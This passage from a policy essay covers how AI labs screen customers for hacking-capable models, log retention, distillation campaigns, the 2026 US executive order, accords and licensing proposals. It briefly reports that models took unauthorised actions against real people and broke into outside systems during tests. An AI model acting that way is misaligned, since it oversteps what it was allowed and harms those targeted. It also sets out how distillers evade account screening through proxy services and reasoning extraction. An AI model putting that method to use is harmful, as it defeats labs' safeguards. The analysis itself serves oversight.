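2. The administrator photographs a passport or other government ID and may have to take a live selfie.
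3. If the firm has no recognised accreditation, it must show that it has existed for at least a year, advertises its services and employs two certified testers. It also needs a recent client reference, contract or test report. A LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.
4. It declares that it has measures such as background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic.
5. Anthropic aims to reply within two weeks, though demand has slowed its reviews.
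6. If Anthropic approves, the firm can use the model on its own systems. It needs a further approval to work for clients, who may receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed.

OpenAI forbids users of Daybreak to resell it or put it in products for customers, and says that a commercial contract does not guarantee access. Anthropic also runs a biology programme, which it developed with the US government. OpenAI's biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that already have service agreements and can show good biosafety and security controls.

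These checks are far more thorough than any publicly known in the spyware trade, but they are better at establishing who the customer is than at policing each use. An in-house testing team, for example, has to confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test. Anthropic does not see those approvals, so a dishonest employee at an approved firm could still attack a stranger's network, and Anthropic would have to detect the attack from the requests.

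### Keeping the logs

Anthropic argues that it cannot catch some misuse by examining requests one at a time. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. Each attempt may look like a harmless mistake. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore kept prompts and answers for its strongest models for 30 days, even for businesses that had previously paid for "zero data retention", under which the lab stores nothing after answering.

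Under the policy, nobody at Anthropic can read the logs by default. Automated systems search them, a small group of reviewers can open conversations those systems flag, and a record that the reviewers cannot alter shows each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is investigating misuse or the law requires it to keep them.

Business customers objected, and OpenAI saw a commercial opportunity. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep zero retention available to eligible API customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that OpenAI's new Private Safety Processing looks for suspicious patterns across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Customers keep the stored data in their own cloud. OpenAI reserves the right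 to withdraw zero retention for particular models.

About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention until the system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period.

Anthropic's new system keeps automated monitoring, but the customer normally carries out any human review. This suits a hospital that wants to catch one reckless employee, but it works poorly if the customer's managers are behind the misuse, because they would be reviewing their own conduct.

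### What sellers can see

An AI lab that hosts its model receives every request and, if it keeps the logs, can look for patterns afterwards. Less is known about what spyware vendors can see. NSO Group said it left the use of Pegasus to its clients, but it cut some of them off for abuse, so it could learn of some misuse.

A lab can read a customer's requests but often can't tell their purpose. A request to break into a particular server looks the same whether or not the server's owner hired the person making it. A lab also can't see the requests at all when a customer runs its own copy of the model, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.

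### Distillation

Distillation became the largest known failure of customer screening. The method is common and often harmless, since labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It becomes a dispute when a competitor does it to somebody else's model against the seller's terms. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a campaign works roughly like this:

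1. A lab that cannot open accounts legitimately buys access from a proxy service, which runs thousands of accounts under false identities and spreads the requests among them.
2. The lab sends large numbers of prompts on the skills it wants, such as writing software or using other programs.
3. It may ask the model to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to grade other answers against a checklist.
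4. It trains its own model on the results.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of this. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

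On 10 June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that they concentrated on software engineering and on multi-step tasks that the model carries out by itself.

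28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1,152 exchanges per account

Over those 45 days, that averages about 26 a day per account, which a single programmer could easily exceed. A few accounts may have carried much of the traffic, but a limit on each account's use would probably have either missed most of this campaign or blocked many honest customers. Closing accounts one at a time would not have helped much either, since closing 1,000 of them would have cut the operators' traffic by only about 4 per cent until they opened replacements.

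False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a lab has 2 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 20,000 honest ones, so if the lab suspended every flagged account, nearly half of the suspensions would hit honest customers.

A lab therefore has to look for groups of accounts. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, coordinated timing and variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. To hide these patterns, the proxy services mix in unrelated customers' requests. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful to distillers. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning,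 which distillers had done to extract that reasoning.

Anthropic says it traced some accounts to named DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check the records behind these claims, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in them because it competes with the accused companies. Publishing the records would show distillers how Anthropic found them. Meta faced the same difficulty in October, when a judge rejected its accusation against NSO for lack of evidence. OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba-linked users gives Anthropic's account some independent support.

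The US government has taken the labs' side. In April the White House accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an industrial scale. On 8 September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in a public advisory on distillation, The Next Web reported that month. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November.

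The Chinese officials were right that the technique is standard, but that does not answer the charge of false identities. The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. This disagreement affects policy because better customer screening will slow Chinese labs only to the extent that they depend on the outputs of American models.

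### Testing the spyware comparison

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing* (2026) treats the Singapore sales and distillation as two forms of one problem, which is that sellers do not know who is really buying. Controls that rely on lists of companies and countries soon fall out of date because owners set up new companies. The spyware vendors in the Council's *Mythical Beasts* dataset, including QuaDream with its company in Cyprus, repeatedly set up new companies in this way. The article recommends keeping export controls on AI and adding four measures.

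The Atlantic Council proposes regulating the whole chain of sellers and buyers by making AI resellers and business customers disclose their real owners. This is a know-your-customer rule, like those that require banks to check whose money they handle. It would be easier to impose on AI than on spyware, because a handful of labs and cloud companies sell most access to the leading American models, while the spyware trade is spread across hundreds of obscure firms.

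Labs would struggle to screen their customers because they would have to check the owners of hundreds of thousands of businesses, and a proxy service with invented identities would lie. Checking only heavy users would miss accounts like those in the Alibaba campaign, which averaged 26 exchanges a day. A better compromise is to ask for proof of identity before granting access to the most dangerous abilities, as the labs already do, and to accept that distillers will still reach the rest. The Atlantic Council also suggests expanding the Commerce Department's rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, but Commerce has suspended the rule until January 2027.

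**Labs can screen people as well as companies.** Spyware founders often reappear at new companies, so checking for their names can help identify risky ones. The same check could expose a Singapore subsidiary whose director also runs a restricted parent company. It would do little against a proxy service, whose account holders may not exist. The article sensibly limits the check to officers, controlling owners and named beneficiaries, because a wider list would cast suspicion on thousands of Chinese engineers who have done nothing wrong.

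The Treasury's rules on American investment abroad mainly concern semiconductors, and the Atlantic Council would extend them to offensive AI. Such rules can constrain small spyware vendors, which need investors. They would have little effect on Alibaba, because it can pay for Claude from its own revenue and buying access to a model is not an investment. They might matter more to a young Chinese lab seeking American investment.

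When a lab hosts its own model, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore has to send its requests to the lab's computers, and the lab can refuse them without Singapore's help. Israel had no such control over what a spyware vendor did once the vendor had moved to Cyprus. The Atlantic Council underrates the labs' advantage when it warns that rules for three American labs achieve little if Chinese companies can use subsidiaries outside American jurisdiction.

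The labs need help to learn who owns a subsidiary or runs a proxy service, and some governments have reasons not to provide it. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) describes how Singapore promotes itself as a place both the U.S. and China can trust. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened labs there, Anthropic is hiring, and Tencent has increased its investment.

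In January 2024 the US Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained powerful AI models. The proposal covered rented computing power, so it would not have applied to customers who only asked a hosted model questions.

### The cost to honest customers

Better screening means the labs learn more about all their users. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona, an outside company, holds users' ID photographs and selfies, that Anthropic can view them when it needs to, and that neither company may use them for marketing. The companies may have to hand over the images in response to a valid legal demand. TechRadar reported that some users were already worried about what would happen to the data.

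The retained prompts may reveal more about a customer than the passport does. People give these models contracts, medical questions and unreleased software, and a company may be legally unable to leave such material with a supplier. The 30-day limit and the record of who opened each conversation reduce this risk but do not remove it. Foreign applicants have another concern, because the US government takes part in reviewing Specialized Access. A European power company would have to tell reviewers, including American officials, which attacks on its own kind of equipment it wanted to rehearse.

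The labs also profit from the customers they are supposed to refuse. Anthropic gave up substantial revenue when it barred Chinese-owned firms, which is good evidence that it meant the rule. But its data retention policy lasted less than three months in its strict form, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports. Anthropic relaxed it after customers complained and its main rival offered a more convenient option. The new system may catch misuse just as well, but Anthropic exempted eligible customers before the system was ready.

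A lab that screens its customers can also favour its own products. Anthropic sells a security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. A security company that wants to build a rival product on the same model needs Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. The restriction has a good safety reason, because a customer who can prompt the model could ask it for an attack. It also protects Claude Security from competition, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

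Banks have similar conflicts, but the law specifies what they must check, and examiners inspect their files. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a security team's access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A firm that Anthropic turns down may reapply to the company after seven days.

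## 2023–2026: pre-release testing, licensing and voluntary accords for AI labs

No US agency can inspect how AI labs screen their customers. Since 2023, governments have focused instead on trying to test models before release, mostly with the labs' consent.

### Promises, agreements and disclosure laws

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised President Joe Biden's White House that they would test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Eight more, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The White House could not enforce these promises. Biden then ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office (AFP, 2026).

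Testing agreements lasted longer. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share models with the Commerce Department office that became CAISI, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The office can tell a lab about a problem, but the agreements do not let it demand a model or delay a release.

California and New York passed laws requiring disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

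The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025 developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the Act lets the European Commission fine violators up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and order a model off the market. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, nor do they need state permission in California or New York.

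### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints. By early May 2026, after Anthropic had shown what Mythos could do, his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

A draft order that month reportedly allowed for a voluntary review of up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it after his adviser David Sacks objected (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). Sacks then secured a 30-day limit and kept the review voluntary, although some officials wanted to make it compulsory (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*).

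Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with five steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defence agency develop a classified benchmark of how well models can hack, and a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether its model crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
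3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.
5. The developer releases the model to the public when it wants to.

The order's 30 days are the period before release to the trusted partners, though press reports usually describe them as the period before public release. If the partners get access before the public does, the public could wait longer than a month.

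The benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered.

The order also bars using this section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause gives developers limited protection because it applies only to that section. It did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export law ten days later to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, notes that developers keep control of release dates, but expects that the voluntary terms may become procurement standards and contract requirements.

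### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies reviewed the finished framework at the White House. The administration had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. The framework reportedly covers models that are state of the art, pose a national security risk and have private weights. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined the first two conditions. Developers submit nearly finished models, which stay in high-security environments that log all access.

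The developer's own employees would have only limited use of the model during the review. This would partly close a gap in earlier proposals, which did not cover what a lab does with a model before release. It would also stop the lab, for up to a month, from using its best model for its own research.

Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary lead the work jointly. A lab that disagrees with one of them has no obvious place to appeal.

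*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said that open-weight models are exempt. The exemption is defensible while open models trail the best private ones, since reviewing a model that adds nothing new would waste time. But it depends on how a developer distributes a model, not on what the model can do. If an open-weight model ever took the lead, it would need the most careful review, because nobody could recall it after release.

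In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the Washington nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 28 groups asked Trump to publish the White House's AI framework. They were unlikely allies, ranging from the consumer organisation Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. This position is reasonable. The hacking tests should stay secret because a developer could use them to train a model to do well or badly on them, a risk that doesn't apply to the deadlines, the definitions or the name of the responsible official.

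The labs could decline to take part, though refusing might be risky. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. In late June, officials had approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one.

Two later reports cast doubt on whether independent testing will survive. In the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to give the institute their new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Conner asks whether the American framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments, a question outsiders cannot answer. In November, PBS News' *AP sources*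 (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The September accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

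- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it should not touch;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Large companies already organise financial auditing this way, and the structure is sensible. Its weakness is that no report goes further than the company's own board. The accord creates no legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that laws might follow.

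Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, but Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

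### Enforcement without a licence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, may be able to turn some of these promises into obligations. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena seeks evidence and does not in itself accuse a company of wrongdoing. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

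The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new law. Suppose a lab tells customers that an outside auditor reviews its controls before every release, then skips an audit. No one can punish the lab under the accord, but the FTC could call the statement deceptive if it was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order that binds the company for years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order.

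This approach covers any company that makes a public promise, whether or not it signed an accord. But it applies only after the deception, when the harm may already have happened, and it gives lawyers a reason to keep safety promises vague. A company that promises nothing is hard to charge with deception, though the FTC could still argue that its conduct was unfair.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026. They differ most in what the government could do before a release.

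- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models and a government power to block unsafe ones, which a company could challenge in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary might be able to demand evidence of reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).
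- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit advanced models to an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Daily and colleagues quote Hawley's view that the June order did not go far enough.
- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would give oversight to civilian officials. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".
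- The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would make labs obtain permits to work on advanced AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would define "advanced" and have complete access to labs' data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

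The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill that month (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must start again. Democrats will then have the majority, and some want much stricter rules, but Trump can still veto them. A law requiring permits to train models therefore looks unlikely before 2029, but a narrower power to block releases has support in both parties.

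### The case for and against licensing

The safety argument for a licence is that some mistakes cannot be undone. If officials withdraw a dangerous hosted model, customers still have any attack plans they have already made with its help. Competition also pushes labs to release models early.

After models at several labs broke into outside systems during tests, ARI (2026) and other groups urged senators to make independent audits mandatory. They argued that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to reveal. Gao reports that Anthropic itself supports mandatory testing and giving the government power to block high-risk models.

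Companies might also prefer a licence to improvised instructions. Anthropic had no published test to prepare for when Commerce sent its letter in June. Five Democratic senators later complained that labs needed clear rules instead of shifting, improvised instructions. A good licensing law would set deadlines, require written reasons for each decision and let a judge review it.

But each week of review also keeps a model from people who would use it well, such as engineers who fix software flaws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the secret framework was becoming more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

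Licensing also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If a review cost $5 million in staff time, security and legal advice, a lab with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025 per cent of its revenue on it, and a start-up with $50 million would spend 10 per cent. A threshold that exempts all but the most capable models would protect most start-ups, but a start-up that had just built one of those models would still bear the full cost. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest companies already benefit from having read rules that others have not.

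The most serious objection to licensing in the United States is favouritism, which worries both competitors with similar products and civil libertarians. A judge found that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic largely because of the company's public criticism. An official who can refuse a licence can punish a critic less visibly. But the government punished Anthropic without any licensing law, so the lack of one is poor protection. The objection is stronger against a licence that officials can refuse at their discretion than against one with published criteria and a right to sue.

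### Satellite tiers for AI models

The tiers of the US satellite licence limit officials' discretion and could be adapted to AI. A model that led the field would start in Tier 3. It would fall to Tier 2 when another American lab matched it, and to Tier 1 when a foreign or open-weight model did. Officials could no longer interrupt sales of a model in Tier 1.

The time a model spends in each tier depends on how quickly others catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the overall leaders by about three months on average. That figure is more than a year old, averages many skills and may understate the gap in hacking, so longer gaps are worth trying too.

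Suppose an American lab releases a hosted model on 1 March 2027 that is better than any other at breaking into well-defended networks. A second American lab matches it two months later.

| Open-weight models catch up after | Time in Tier 3 | Time in Tier 2 | Tier 1 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 1 June 2027 |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 1 September 2027 |
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months | 1 March 2028 |

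With the three-month lag, the government would lose all its licensing powers over the model by June, so a year-long condition of the kind a satellite firm can face would be pointless.

The satellite timetable of up to 67 days is also too slow. If the lab had to wait that long to release a finished model, and foreign developers kept improving at the same pace, its 92-day lead would shrink to 25 days. The lead would probably shrink by less, because foreign labs cannot distil an unreleased model. Still, the 30-day window in the June order suits AI better.

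Officials would need to make three other changes to adapt the satellite rule to AI. The rule's temporary conditions end in Tier 2, which makes little sense if two American labs both have a dangerous ability that foreign buyers can't get elsewhere. For AI, the conditions should continue until a supplier outside American control catches up. Officials should also assign a tier to each dangerous ability, since a model may lead in hacking and be ordinary in biology. And CAISI would have to keep testing foreign and open-weight models so that officials know when to lower a tier.

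The rule against moving a satellite back to a stricter tier would work better for AI than for satellites. Published weights stay available whatever happens to their developer, so a model that has reached Tier 1 would normally belong there permanently.

A model in Tier 1 could still be dangerous, so a temporary licence would mainly give defenders time. If the government had the model for 30 days, trusted partners then had it for another 30, and open-weight models caught up 92 days after public release, defenders would have 152 days to repair their systems before attackers could run an equivalent model without safeguards. This assumes the lab's own safeguards hold until then.

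### Who can enforce a voluntary code?

The codes for AI labs have much less behind them than the one for private security companies.

| Code | Who checks compliance? | Who can expel a member? | Do buyers require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private security code | Its association, with outside certifiers | The association | Yes, including the State Department and the UN |
| 2023 White House commitments | Nobody | Nobody | No |
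| September 2026 accord | Each company's auditors and board | Nobody | No |
| Paris Call | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No one announced | No requirement announced |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission | Not needed, because the law also binds companies that do not sign | The law does this work |

The European code is the exception because a developer can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still comply and prove it another way.

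The September accord comes closest to a real check because it calls for outside auditors. But outsiders also need to see what the auditors examined and found. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the country should not trust AI's high-stakes outputs without verifiable evidence. The companies could publish a summary of each audit without exposing their security measures.

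Expulsion would be a weak penalty in a group of six. If the others expelled Google, the group would lose a large part of the industry, and Google's customers would hardly notice. The private security association has enough members to expel one without losing so much of its industry.

Buyers are the most promising source of pressure. Many businesses already refuse to buy cloud software unless the seller can show an independent accountant's report on its security controls. Banks and hospitals, which supply far more of AI labs' revenue than governments do, could ask the labs for the accord's audits in the same way. The US government could also make the audits a condition of its contracts. So far, as a buyer, it has mainly demanded that labs permit "any lawful use", which concerns what the customer may do rather than how safe the model is.

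### Private governance

Some people want to combine a private code with public authority. Google's Kent Walker has proposed an independent body, backed by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models, according to Gao. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) had worked out a fuller version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It would work in four steps:

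1. The government authorises private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers.
2. A developer chooses whether to join one, and accepts its audits if it does.
3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing the model.
4. The government can withdraw a body's authority if it does its job badly.

Private bodies can pay more than CAISI to attract experts and can rewrite a technical standard in weeks, whereas Congress has spent years on AI without passing a general law. The protection from lawsuits gives labs a reason to join that the accord does not offer. Private bodies also make it harder for a president to punish a disfavoured lab, though he could still pressure the officials who authorise the bodies.

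Critics doubt that an oversight body can be strict with the companies that pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments while collecting fees from the sellers. If several oversight bodies compete for labs, the most lenient may attract the most members. The pressure to be lenient is worse than it was for the rating agencies because there are so few frontier labs that losing one could bankrupt a body.

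The lawsuit protection is also controversial because anyone a customer harms with a certified model could lose the chance to sue its developer. ARI and its allies told the Senate that the government, not the companies, must set the standards and make audits mandatory. Google's version would keep audits voluntary, so it is open to that objection.

Better design could meet some of these criticisms. Every lab could pay a levy into a common fund, and the government could assign auditors so that no lab could choose a lenient one. Courts could withhold the protection from a developer that misled its auditor. But compulsory membership and assigned auditors would bring the scheme close to a public licence with private inspectors, and it would need the law that Congress has not managed to pass.
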